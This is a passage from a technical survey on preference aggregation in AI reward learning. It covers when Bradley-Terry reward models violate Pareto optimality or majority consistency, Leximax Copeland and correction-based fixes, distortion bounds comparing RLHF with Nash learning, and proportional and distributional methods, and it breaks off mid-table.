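*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a more direct explanation. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss contains a term for each side. A large reward gap in either direction makes one of these terms large, so the fit keeps the gap moderate. If the disputed comparisons point in enough different directions to span the feature space, they limit the size of θ as a whole. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget that training allocates where it reduces the loss most, which favours directions that many comparisons share and pairs whose features lie far apart.

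In the six-response instance, c and c′ are only about 0.11 apart. Ranking them wrongly gives a loss of 0.702, compared with 0.693 for a tie. Ranking them correctly would require θ₂ to be more than twice θ₁, which would worsen the fit on the longer comparisons.

An explicit budget can produce a violation with one annotator and three responses. Suppose that the annotator's parameter vector is (0.5, 1) and that the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a, c, b. Now restrict θ to length one. The three comparisons contribute

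log(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + log(1 + e^(−(1.1θ₁ − 0.1θ₂))) + log(1 + e^(−0.1(θ₂ − θ₁))).

The first two terms compare a with b and with c, and both fall mainly when θ₁ rises. The third compares c with b and hardly changes, because c and b are so close. The loss reaches its minimum of 1.34 at about θ = (0.998, 0.055). This vector gives c a reward of −0.094 and ranks it below b, although the only annotator prefers c to b. Every unit vector that ranks c above b has a loss of more than 1.49.

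Without the restriction on length, the developer could multiply the annotator's own vector by a growing constant and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, with all three pairs in the right order. With several annotators, disagreement prevents this even without a limit. Hollender and Kraiczy also reduce the original construction from six responses to four. In two dimensions, a linear reward can give three responses that do not lie on a line any reward gaps, so they cannot produce a violation without an explicit budget.

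Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto optimality matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rather than a large pool of people. Large pools are seldom unanimous. With principles as voters, a violation would give a higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

### Polynomials and small neural networks

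Making the reward more flexible does not restore the guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three annotators whose preferences are linear.

A linear reward gives the simplest example. Two annotators care only about the first feature and the third only about the second. They compare w = (0, 0), w′ = (δ, δ), y ≈ (1.52, −2.04) and z ≈ (1.88, −2.75), where δ is a very small positive number. All three prefer w′ to w because it has more of both features. On every other pair, the first two annotators outvote the third, so the majority prefers y to w and z to y. Each of these steps adds to the first feature but takes away more of the second, so the best linear reward is close to −x₁ − x₂. This reward matches the majority's order for w, y and z, but it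 falls as both features rise, so it ranks w above w′.

A polynomial of higher degree could bend near w and correct the mistake. To prevent this, the proof adds more responses that −x₁ − x₂ already fits as well as possible. For degree k, it places k + 1 responses on each of k lines, so no other polynomial of that degree gives them all the same rewards as −x₁ − x₂ does. The construction needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses in total, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten.

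A second theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For every width of at least two, training can violate Pareto optimality under some finite bound on the parameters. The construction uses 27 responses for a width of two and 1,683 for a width of ten.

In both theorems, the set of responses depends on the reward class. A polynomial of degree ten fails on some set of 112 responses, but it could give any rewards to a set of three or four, and the Borda theorem would then apply. The results rule out a guarantee for every data set, but they do not show how often a particular model violates unanimity on ordinary data.

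### Comparisons that cover every direction

If the budget explanation is right, balanced data should help. With linear rewards, a comparison depends only on the difference x = x_a − x_b. The direction of x determines which annotators prefer a, and its length affects the comparison's influence on the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training on an idealised data set, where the differences have length one and cover all directions uniformly, satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two annotators' reward vectors point in different directions. The guarantee holds for every pair of points in the feature space, including responses that nobody has compared.

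For the logistic loss there is a short argument. Write v_i for annotator i's parameter vector, scaled to length one, and q(x) for the share of annotators who prefer direction x. At the best θ,

∫ x σ(⟨θ, x⟩) dx = ∫ x q(x) dx,

where x runs over all directions. By symmetry, the left side points in the same direction as θ. On the right, each annotator contributes a vector of the same length in direction v_i. So θ points in the direction of the average of the v_i. If every annotator prefers direction x, the average does too.

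Hollender and Kraiczy's own proof covers a wider class of losses. If θ reverses a unanimous preference, they rotate it towards that preference without changing its length. This brings θ closer to every annotator's direction and lowers the loss, so the original θ was not optimal.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Suppose 60% of annotators care only about the first feature and 40% only about the second. Training on uniform data gives a θ proportional to (3, 2). If response A scores 1 higher than response B on the first feature and 2 lower on the second, 60% of annotators prefer A, but the fitted model gives A the lower reward because 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 is negative. To agree with the majority on every possible pair, θ would have to ignore the second feature. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable, since θ would jump from one group's direction to the other's as soon as the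 second group's share passed 50%.

It matters that the differences have equal lengths as well as uniform directions. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a violation in which directions are uniform, but vertical differences are slightly longer than horizontal ones and two groups of annotators have almost opposite preferences. Variation in length is harmless if it is unrelated to direction and to the annotator.

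A developer can equalise lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy do not establish how many comparisons a good approximation needs, and feature vectors often have hundreds of entries. Uniformity also depends on the choice of features. Doubling one feature leaves the set of possible linear rewards unchanged, because halving its weight in θ cancels the change, but it changes which collections of comparisons count as uniform. The clone-robust loss in the previous section has a similar weakness.

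### Rules built on majorities

Training on majority decisions satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality when the reward is unrestricted. Ge and colleagues show that with linear rewards it satisfies only the first. No rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each pairwise majority and must output a ranking that a linear reward can produce.

The proof uses nine responses, each with four features. In eight of them, one feature is 1 or −1 and the others are 0. The ninth, c*, has all four features equal to 1/5. Under a linear reward with weights θ_i, the reward of c* is at most four-fifths of the largest |θ_i|, while one of the other eight has a reward equal to the largest |θ_i|, so no linear reward can rank c* first.

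Five annotators each rank one of the four positive responses first and c* second. At most two of them share a first choice, so c* beats every other response by majority. The rule still has to rank some other response above c*. For each response that it might rank there, Ge and colleagues construct five rankings with the same pairwise majorities in which nobody puts that response first. In that population, everyone prefers c* to the response that the rule ranks above it. The rule cannot avoid this mistake because it depends only on the pairwise majorities, which are the same in all of these populations.

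A rule therefore needs to know which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues' solution, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses this information directly.

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins, which gives its Copeland score.
2. Require every response to rank above any response to which all annotators prefer it.
3. Give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can rank first while meeting the requirement.
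4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the last.

Each feasibility check is a small linear programme, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, which means the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. It cannot satisfy the Condorcet winner criterion, because in the nine-response example no linear reward puts the Condorcet winner first.

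These guarantees assume that every annotator's ranking is feasible. Any annotator's ranking then respects all the unanimous preferences, so at least one acceptable output exists. As Nasipuri and colleagues point out, the rule may be unable to fill even the first place if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, and a developer can check the assumption only by collecting complete rankings. The rule also requires knowing which response the majority prefers in each pair and whether that preference is unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from samples, or fitting a parameter vector to each person's answers. The rule determines a ranking of the given responses, but many values of θ produce that ranking, and they may rank new responses differently.

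### A separate correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption of linear annotators and allow each response a correction s(a):

r(a) = ⟨θ, x_a⟩ + s(a).

They choose the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms, using the linear programme

minimise Σ_a |s(a)|

subject to r(a) − r(b) ≥ η for every required pair, and −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every feature j.

The number η > 0 is the margin by which a must lead b. The required pairs are the majority preferences, including all unanimous ones. If the majorities form a cycle, the developer orders the responses from fewest to most majority defeats and drops the majorities that contradict this order. When annotators have transitive rankings, this step never removes a unanimous preference. It also keeps every majority for a Condorcet winner, which has no defeats and comes first. The corrected reward therefore satisfies Pareto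 optimality, pairwise majority consistency, the Condorcet winner criterion and majority consistency, whatever the features are.

The total correction for m responses is at most η⌊m²/4⌋. Setting θ to zero, so that the features contribute nothing, and spacing the corrections η apart reaches this bound. The bound is tight up to a factor of two, because a unanimous ranking of all the responses forces a total of at least (η/2)⌊m²/4⌋ when the features are so close together that θ cannot separate any pair by more than η/2.

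A small total is weak evidence that a linear reward nearly satisfies the axioms, because the developer can shrink the total by choosing a smaller η. With m = 2,000 responses, η⌊m²/4⌋ is a million times η, and the total must be well below that to show that the features help much in satisfying the required pairs. A total of zero proves that some linear reward satisfies all the required pairs, but a positive total does not prove that none does, because η may exceed the largest margin that θ can achieve within its limits.

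The corrections also exist only for responses in the data. For new responses, the developer must use the linear part alone, without any of the guarantees. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four responses each have one feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the smallest total correction is 3.03, but the linear part then orders four of the six pairs wrongly.

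A second programme adds a penalty for each required pair on which the linear part falls short of the margin. In the example, a penalty weight of 30 raises the total correction to 4.95 and reduces the linear part's errors to two pairs, the fewest possible. The total correction stays below (η + R√d)⌊m²/4⌋ for any weight, where R is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a required pair. In Nasipuri and colleagues' experiments, the linear part from this programme violated fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

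### Coarser and finer representations

So far the features have been fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines what happens when the developer changes them. Its reward has the form r(a) = g(φ(a)), where φ computes the features and g can be any function of them, so responses with the same features must have the same reward.

If both responses in each pair come independently from D, the Borda theorem applies to groups of responses with identical features. Groups whose members have a higher average Borda score, weighted by D, get a higher reward. The reward model can therefore violate Pareto optimality in another way, since a response that everyone prefers may share its features with much worse ones.

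Dong and colleagues compare the loss with the lowest value that any set of predicted win rates could achieve, even one that no single reward can produce. Let P̃(a≻b) be the average preference rate over all pairs that φ cannot distinguish from (a, b). The excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

average KL(P(a≻b), P̃(a≻b)) + average KL(P̃(a≻b), σ(r(a) − r(b))).

The first part, the embedding loss, measures the information that φ discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single reward fits the preferences that φ preserves. The split is exact because r makes the same prediction for all pairs that φ cannot distinguish, so the second part depends only on the average preference rate of those pairs.

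In Dong and colleagues' example, three equally common responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. The best reward gives the following losses.

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

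A model with only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it cannot detect the cycle. Adding the second feature lets the model distinguish all three responses, but no reward can fit the cycle.

For more general data, Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at least

2e + ½ [log((1 + 2h)/(1 − 2h))]² C.

Here e is the average squared difference between P and P̃, and C is a weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least h. The bound covers rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than P̃. As φ becomes finer, e cannot rise and a lower bound on C cannot fall, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that C itself may not rise steadily.

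They conclude that the richest representation can be worse than an intermediate one. But if a finer representation preserves every distinction the coarser one makes, and g is unrestricted, every reward available with the coarser one is still available. The lowest achievable total loss on the population therefore cannot rise, and any increase in the agreement cost is at most as large as the fall in the embedding loss. In practice, a finer representation can do worse only because of factors such as limits on g, imperfect optimisation or too little data. A low agreement cost does not show that the aggregation is fair, because a coarse representation may achieve it by giving the same reward to responses about which people strongly disagree.

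### Networks whose features are trained

Developers of large reward models usually train the features along with the final layer, and no theorem here fully covers that case. Ge and colleagues assume fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy let training change a hidden layer, but their network has only one such layer, of fixed width, with two inputs and bounded parameters. They conjecture that unanimity can also fail for deeper networks and for transformers of fixed architecture, the type of network behind language models, when these take fixed embeddings as input.

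Dong and colleagues consider joint training of features and reward. In their model, the policy shifts towards responses with higher rewards after each round and generates the next round's data. Each shift maximises reward under a KL penalty towards the previous round's policy, with no penalty towards a fixed reference model such as π_ref. Dong and colleagues prove that the embedding error and the share of cycles are not guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and that the process can settle only where all responses in the data have the same reward. These results concern repeated data collection and do not cover the usual case of training a reward model once on a fixed data set.

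Whether the limits matter depends roughly on the number of responses relative to the number of features. Nasipuri and colleagues show that if m responses have d features in general position, meaning without special alignments, a linear reward can produce every ranking as long as m ≤ d + 1. A model with hundreds of features can therefore produce any ranking of nine responses to a single prompt. The difficulty comes from sharing θ across prompts. Nasipuri and colleagues' data combine 2,000 responses with 768 features, well above the limit of 769 responses.

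A large network with all its layers trained may be flexible enough to score each response in its training data almost independently. The Borda theorem would then describe those scores, but it would not extend to the scores of new responses, which the network must still base on what it learned from the training data.

The violations in these proofs also involve responses with nearly identical features and small reward gaps. A version of Pareto optimality that ignored small gaps, like the one Dai and Fleisig propose, might not count these cases as violations. Whether they matter in practice depends on what the features capture. For example, two answers that differ by one wrong digit might have very similar features even though every annotator prefers the correct one.

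## Bounds on lost welfare, and methods that optimise pairwise preferences directly

The voting axioms test whether a ranking respects majorities and unanimous preferences. A developer might instead want the response with the highest average utility, which also depends on how much each annotator gains or loses. The Borda ranking can also fail to put this response first. Anonymous comparisons contain too little information for any method to identify it in every case, but some methods have much better worst-case guarantees than logistic training.

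### Borda scores and average utility

In the running example, training ranks b first, although a comes first by majority rule and by average utility under the figures Siththaranjan and colleagues assign (6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c).

The reason is that a Borda score is an average percentile, as noted earlier. In symbols, when all pairs are equally common,

B(a) = average over annotators z of F_z(u(a, z)),

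where F_z(t) is the share of alternatives that annotator z values below t, plus half the share valued at exactly t. Each alternative counts as tied with itself, so with three alternatives the percentiles are 83, 50 and 17.

| Annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83 | 50 | 17 |
| 30% | 17 | 83 | 50 |
| 10% | 17 | 50 | 83 |
| Average percentile | 57 | 60 | 33 |

If the first group valued a at 1,000 instead of 10, its average utility would rise from 6 to 600, but every percentile would stay the same. By contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on numerical ratings recovers each alternative's average utility, provided that the ratings equal the annotators' utilities. In practice, people may use a rating scale in different ways.

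Majority rule can also conflict with average utility. In the college-admissions example, suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the assistant mentions the Pell Grant, and the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. With two alternatives, the Borda count follows the majority, so training teaches the assistant not to mention the grant.

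Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, with three equally common types of annotator who choose according to Bradley-Terry models.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. It also beats each of the others, though with only 50.3% of the vote. The two measures also differ in the survey on electric vehicles, where the third answer has the highest Borda score and the fourth, "not at all likely", has the highest average reward.

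In all these examples, some alternatives divide people more than others. If each alternative's utility instead varies around its average by independent random amounts with the same distribution, training ranks the alternatives by average utility under the mild condition stated earlier.

### What anonymous comparisons leave out

No other way of processing the comparisons can solve the problem in general, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same comparisons. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example with two alternatives, given earlier, both populations split evenly, but b has the higher average utility in one and a in the other.

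That example assumes that annotators always choose the alternative they value more. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem remains when annotators choose at random, unless the probability of choosing a is a linear function of the difference in reward. The logistic function is not linear, so the problem remains when it gives the choice probabilities, as the following pair of populations shows.

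| | One third of annotators | Two thirds of annotators | Whole population | Average reward of a minus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | choose a 90% of the time | choose a 30% of the time | 50% | 0.17 |
| Second population | choose a 10% of the time | choose a 70% of the time | 50% | −0.17 |

Shirali and colleagues prove a related result for any continuous model of choice. If all the rewards in any population are multiplied by 1,000, and indifferent annotators are added until the original population is one thousandth of the total, the average rewards do not change. But at least 99.9% of the labels are then random, with either response equally likely to be chosen. With a large enough multiplier, any fixed number of labels becomes practically useless for ranking the responses by average reward.

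### Average reward and the cost of learning it

Average reward is hard to learn, but there is an argument for using it as the target. A person's comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of that person's rewards changes nothing in the data. Shirali and colleagues require the collective ranking to stay the same whichever constants are added to people's rewards. They prove that, under weak regularity conditions, only an affine aggregate (a weighted sum of people's rewards plus a constant) meets this requirement, and the average is the case with equal weights.

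Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, fails the requirement. Suppose one response is worth 2 to each of two people, and another is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. The products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare ranks the first response higher. If we add 2 to both of the second person's utilities, the products become 8 and 9, and the ranking reverses.

Learning the average requires some information about who gave which label. Let m be the average difference in reward between two responses, and let V be its variance across annotators. Then

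P(a≻b) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V.

DPO in effect ignores the second term. When m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement pulls the preference rate towards one half and DPO underestimates the difference. For example, if half the annotators have a difference of 2.5 and half have 0.5, the average is 1.5. The pooled preference rate is 77.3%, which gives a DPO estimate of 1.23. Including the second term, with V = 1, raises the estimate to 1.52.

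Shirali and colleagues add this term to DPO. They also prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises a sum of losses over the data points, cannot consistently estimate V from anonymous labels. Their method therefore needs each label to be paired with another from the same annotator. The corrected DPO is still an approximation and becomes less accurate as disagreement grows.

An exact method needs a label from every type of annotator on every pair. Suppose there are k equally common types, and let g_u be the difference in reward between a and b for type u. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, independent labels give

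P(all types choose a) / P(all types choose b) = exp(Σ_u g_u).

The unanimous labels therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards are k times the average. Shirali and colleagues use only these labels in their loss, and they prove that no consistent loss that trains the policy directly can use the others. If ten types each choose either response half the time, they all agree on only one pair in 512, so the loss discards nearly all the data. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which requires more training and storage.

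Other researchers need less information because they assume more about the annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe two 2026 papers on linear rewards, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and the other *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of annotator types. Response times may also help, because they can indicate how strong a preference is.

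Halpern and colleagues conclude that a developer who knows the distribution of types can optimise any welfare function, including Nash welfare. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' result only if the developer also fixes the constants, for example by setting each person's least preferred response to zero. The ranking then depends partly on that choice.

Average reward has a similar weakness. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses, so it cannot distinguish someone who cares more from someone who answers more carefully. If people always choose the response they value more, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, even unlimited labels, each linked to the annotator who gave it, reveal only each person's ranking.

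### Distortion

Since no method always finds the response with the highest average utility, Gölz and colleagues measure how much utility a method can lose. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that an annotator with utilities u chooses a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). The number η, which they write as β, sets how reliably people choose. With η = 5, an annotator who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a method, with unlimited data, is

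the largest possible value, over all populations, of (highest achievable average utility) / (average utility under the method).

A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility. A distortion of 5 means that, for some populations, it achieves only about a fifth of that.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each annotator supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

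K = (η/2) (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10. A simple construction shows where this comes from. Let η = 10 and suppose that there are many responses. One of them, a, is worth 1 to 1% of annotators and 0 to the rest. Each other response is worth 0 to that 1% and about 0.002 to everyone else. A few strong preferences for a exactly balance many weak ones against it, so every pair splits 50–50. The labels therefore cannot show which response is a, and any method must give some response only a small probability. If that response is a, the method's average utility is close to 0.002, when it could have been 0.01.

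K increases with η, so the guarantee gets worse as annotators choose more reliably. When choices are very noisy, their probabilities are almost linear in utility, so the preference rates nearly determine average utilities. Reliable choices look much the same whether a preference is moderate or strong. In the traditional model, where people choose without noise, distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of alternatives, even for randomised rules and normalised utilities.

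### Nash learning as a game

Munos, Valko and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. It uses the preference rates directly, without converting them into one score per response. Two players each choose a policy, and each policy generates a response. The first player's payoff is the probability P(π≻π′) that a random annotator prefers the response from policy π to the response from policy π′. Training looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

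choose π to maximise the minimum of P(π≻π′) over all π′.

The game is symmetric, so each player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least one half. With one prompt, a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected pairwise majority margin. The margin of a over b is P(a≻b) − P(b≻a). Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984.

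If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it. The Condorcet winner beats every other response by majority, so any lottery that sometimes selects another response loses to it on average. In the running example, the Condorcet winner is a, so Nash learning puts all the probability on a, which has the highest average utility.

If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes responses. With three responses, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 65% prefer c to a. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the lottery selects a with probability 4/9, b with 3/9 and c with 2/9. No response beats this mixture on average. The Borda count would choose b, which scores 0.55 against 0.475 for each of the others.

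### Guarantees for Nash learning and RLHF

Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per annotator. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic function with straight lines, and the argument takes only a few steps. For any two utilities x and y between 0 and 1,

σ(η(x − y)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) x − κ y, with κ = σ(η) − ½.

This holds because the logistic curve never rises faster than η/4 per unit of utility, and for negative differences it lies below a straight line of slope κ through its midpoint. Let U(a) be the average utility of a. Averaging over annotators gives

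P(a≻b) − ½ ≤ (η/4) U(a) − κ U(b).

When a is drawn from a maximal lottery π, the left side is at least zero on average for every rival b. So U(b) ≤ (η/4κ) U(π), where η/4κ = K.

Without a KL penalty, RLHF selects the Borda winner w, which may lose to b by majority, so the proof does not carry over directly. We know only that w does at least as well as b against a response drawn from the sampling distribution D, and that its Borda score is at least one half. Let U(D) be the average utility of a sampled response. The first fact gives U(b) ≤ K U(w) + (K − 1) U(D), and the second gives U(D) ≤ K U(w), so U(b) ≤ K² U(w).

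| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least (1 − o(1))η and at most O(η²) | At least e^(Ω(η)), or unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently |
| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))η | (½ + o(1))η |
| Any method, with one comparison per annotator | At least (½ + o(1))η | At least (½ + o(1))η |

In these bounds, o(1) is a term that vanishes as η grows, O(η²) is at most a constant times η², and e^(Ω(η)) grows at least exponentially in η. If each annotator supplies several comparisons, the bound in the last row still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and other rules that satisfy a relaxed version of the Condorcet loser criterion.

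The worst case for RLHF is thus at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning when η is large and there is no KL limit. Gölz and colleagues note that these results also matter for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the votes of many users.

### Why staying close to the base model matters

The gap between the methods becomes much larger when the policy must stay close to the base model. Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence, which they show is equivalent to using a KL penalty, and compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. A restricted policy may be unable to produce the highest-reward response, so how well training ranks the remaining responses matters. Their Borda scores may depend almost entirely on comparisons with responses that the policy cannot produce.

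For example, let η = 10 and suppose that everyone values c at 1 and b at 0.5, while 2% of annotators value a at 1 and the rest value it at 0. Then a beats c 1.0% of the time, and b beats c 0.67% of the time. b beats a 97% of the time, but if c makes up 99.5% of the sampled responses, a has a higher Borda score than b.

Now suppose the base model produces a and b equally often and never produces c. Any policy that produces c has infinite KL divergence from the base model, so only a and b remain. With a weak KL penalty, RLHF moves nearly all the probability to a.

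| Policy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| RLHF, which selects a | 0.02 |
| Base model, with a and b equally likely | 0.26 |
| Nash learning, which selects b | 0.50 |

RLHF leaves people worse off on average than the base model did. Without the KL limit, both methods would have chosen c, the best response. The loss can grow exponentially because b's win rate against c is about e^(−η/2). A group making up about twice that fraction of people, who value a at 1, is enough to give a the same win rate, and the ratio of average utilities is then about e^(η/2)/4.

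If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit. Again let η = 10, and suppose the base model produces only a, worth 0.1 to everyone, and b, worth 0 to everyone. Response c is worth 1 to everyone, and d is worth 1 to half the annotators and 0 to the rest. If nearly all the labels compare a with c, c with d, or d with b, the fitted reward for c is about 9 above that for a, d is about 1.1 below c, and b is about 1.1 below d. This puts b about 6.8 above a, so RLHF can select b even though it is worth 0 to everyone.

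Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both situations because it compares the available policies directly. The proof above works unchanged if both players must stay within the KL limit. With a penalty, the payoff becomes

P(π≻π′) − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π′, π_ref),

and the guarantee compares the solution with the best policy that is no further from the base model. But the developer does need accurate preference rates for the responses that the policy can produce, so in the last example some labels must compare a with b.

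These examples rely on comparison data that differ greatly from the base model's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. The ICML version focuses on the mismatch between the distribution the training data come from and the base model's outputs.

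Both factors matter in the three-response example. If the comparisons came from the base model, c would never appear and b would win easily. Clipping would also help. The fitted rewards of a and b are about 4.7 and 4.8 below c's, so raising every reward to within 4 of the highest would make the rewards of a and b equal. RLHF with a KL penalty would then leave the base model's even split between them unchanged. The exponential bound is therefore a warning about certain combinations of data and base model, but weak evidence about how RLHF usually performs.

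### The costs of Nash learning

When majorities form a cycle, Nash learning chooses among answers by lottery, so the same prompt can get different answers. Language models already vary their wording, but a lottery may also vary the substance. This could be acceptable for a choice of tone but harder to defend for medical advice or a moral question.

Optimisation is also harder in Nash learning than in RLHF, because the best policy depends on the opponent instead of a fixed score. With a short list of responses, a developer can find the maximal lottery by linear programming. For open-ended text, developers approximate it through self-play, in which the policy competes with versions of itself. They also need a model that predicts the preference rate for any pair of responses.

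Small changes in opinion can change the maximal lottery abruptly. For example, if the share of annotators who prefer a to b falls from 51% to 49%, the lottery switches from always selecting a to always selecting b. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer do not affect the total probability given to it, but approximate copies can also change the lottery abruptly, however close they are to the original. A KL penalty smooths these jumps but keeps the policy closer to the base model.

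Under the same rule, almost half the annotators in the 51–49 case never receive their preferred response. With the two options in the Pell Grant example, Nash learning leaves out the grant, as the Borda count does. It also selects the medium summary in Shirali and colleagues' example, because that summary wins both majority votes by a tiny margin. Low distortion limits the worst-case loss of average utility, but it does not ensure that Nash learning does better than RLHF for every population or shares the benefits fairly.

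### Proportional methods

Proportional methods give each group influence in proportion to its size. In the 51–49 case, a proportional policy would select a 51% of the time and b 49%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "population-proportional alignment". Halpern and colleagues cite it among several proposals for representing different perspectives in parallel.

Exact proportionality is difficult with anonymous comparisons because they don't show how many annotators rank each response first. But the share who rank a first cannot exceed a's lowest preference rate against any rival, because all of them prefer a to every rival. The running example has the following limits.

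| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on first-choice share | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Actual first-choice share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy proportional to the upper limits | 55% | 36% | 9% |

With Siththaranjan and colleagues' utilities, the proportional policy has an average utility of about 4.5, compared with 2.8 from always selecting b, the Borda winner, and 6 from always selecting a. The policy also selects c 9% of the time, although 60% of annotators rank it last. Strict proportionality gives some probability to any response that a small group ranks first, so a developer who wants to exclude harmful responses would need a separate rule.

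Another approach is to train several reward models, often by grouping annotators by demographics or past choices and fitting one model to each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that needs no groups. It fits a small set of reward models so that, for each pair, the share of models that score a above b matches the observed preference rate. Each model has its own consistent ranking, and together they can reproduce a 51–49 split or a majority cycle.

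The developer can then draw one of the resulting policies at random, show the user several responses, or use the policy that best matches the user's stated preferences. The last option could let the admissions assistant mention the Pell Grant to the students who need it. But it requires information about the user at the time of the request, and Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the range of views people encounter.

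## Experiments with reward models and data from real annotators

The theorems assume that the loss reaches its minimum, and most also assume unlimited comparisons. Experiments can show whether ordinary training comes close to these conditions, and rankings by real annotators can show how often the Borda order and the majority conflict. Most of this evidence concerns reward models and rankings of fixed sets of responses, and very little concerns how language models behave after training.

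### A direct test of the Borda prediction

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data in which the Borda order differs sharply from the order by average utility. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context is a coin toss. An alternative a has utility a if it is below 0.8. If it is 0.8 or above, it has utility 2a on heads and 0 on tails. Each alternative's average utility is therefore a, so 1 has the highest average utility.

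With uniform sampling, the Borda score is a + 0.1 below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 from 0.8 upwards.

| Alternative | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The learned scores followed the Borda scores closely and departed from the average utilities, as the theorem predicts. The alternative with the highest average utility ends up level with 0.45 because it loses to almost everything on tails. Ordinary training can therefore come near the theoretical solution in a simple, one-dimensional case. The test used no human judgements, so it doesn't measure how often people's preferences have this pattern.

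### Distributional preference learning

In the same study, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which fits a probability distribution of scores to each response instead of a single one. A wide distribution suggests that the response's value depends heavily on who judges it or by which criterion.

They tried two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). If a beats b, the comparison adds

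−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

to the loss, where Φ is the same function as in the probit model. A large s(a) pulls all of a's predicted win rates towards one half. The categorical version instead fits a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a score drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser, with ties counted as half.

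With the extra parameter, the following distributions nearly reproduce the running example's preference rates of 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c and 90% for b over c.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
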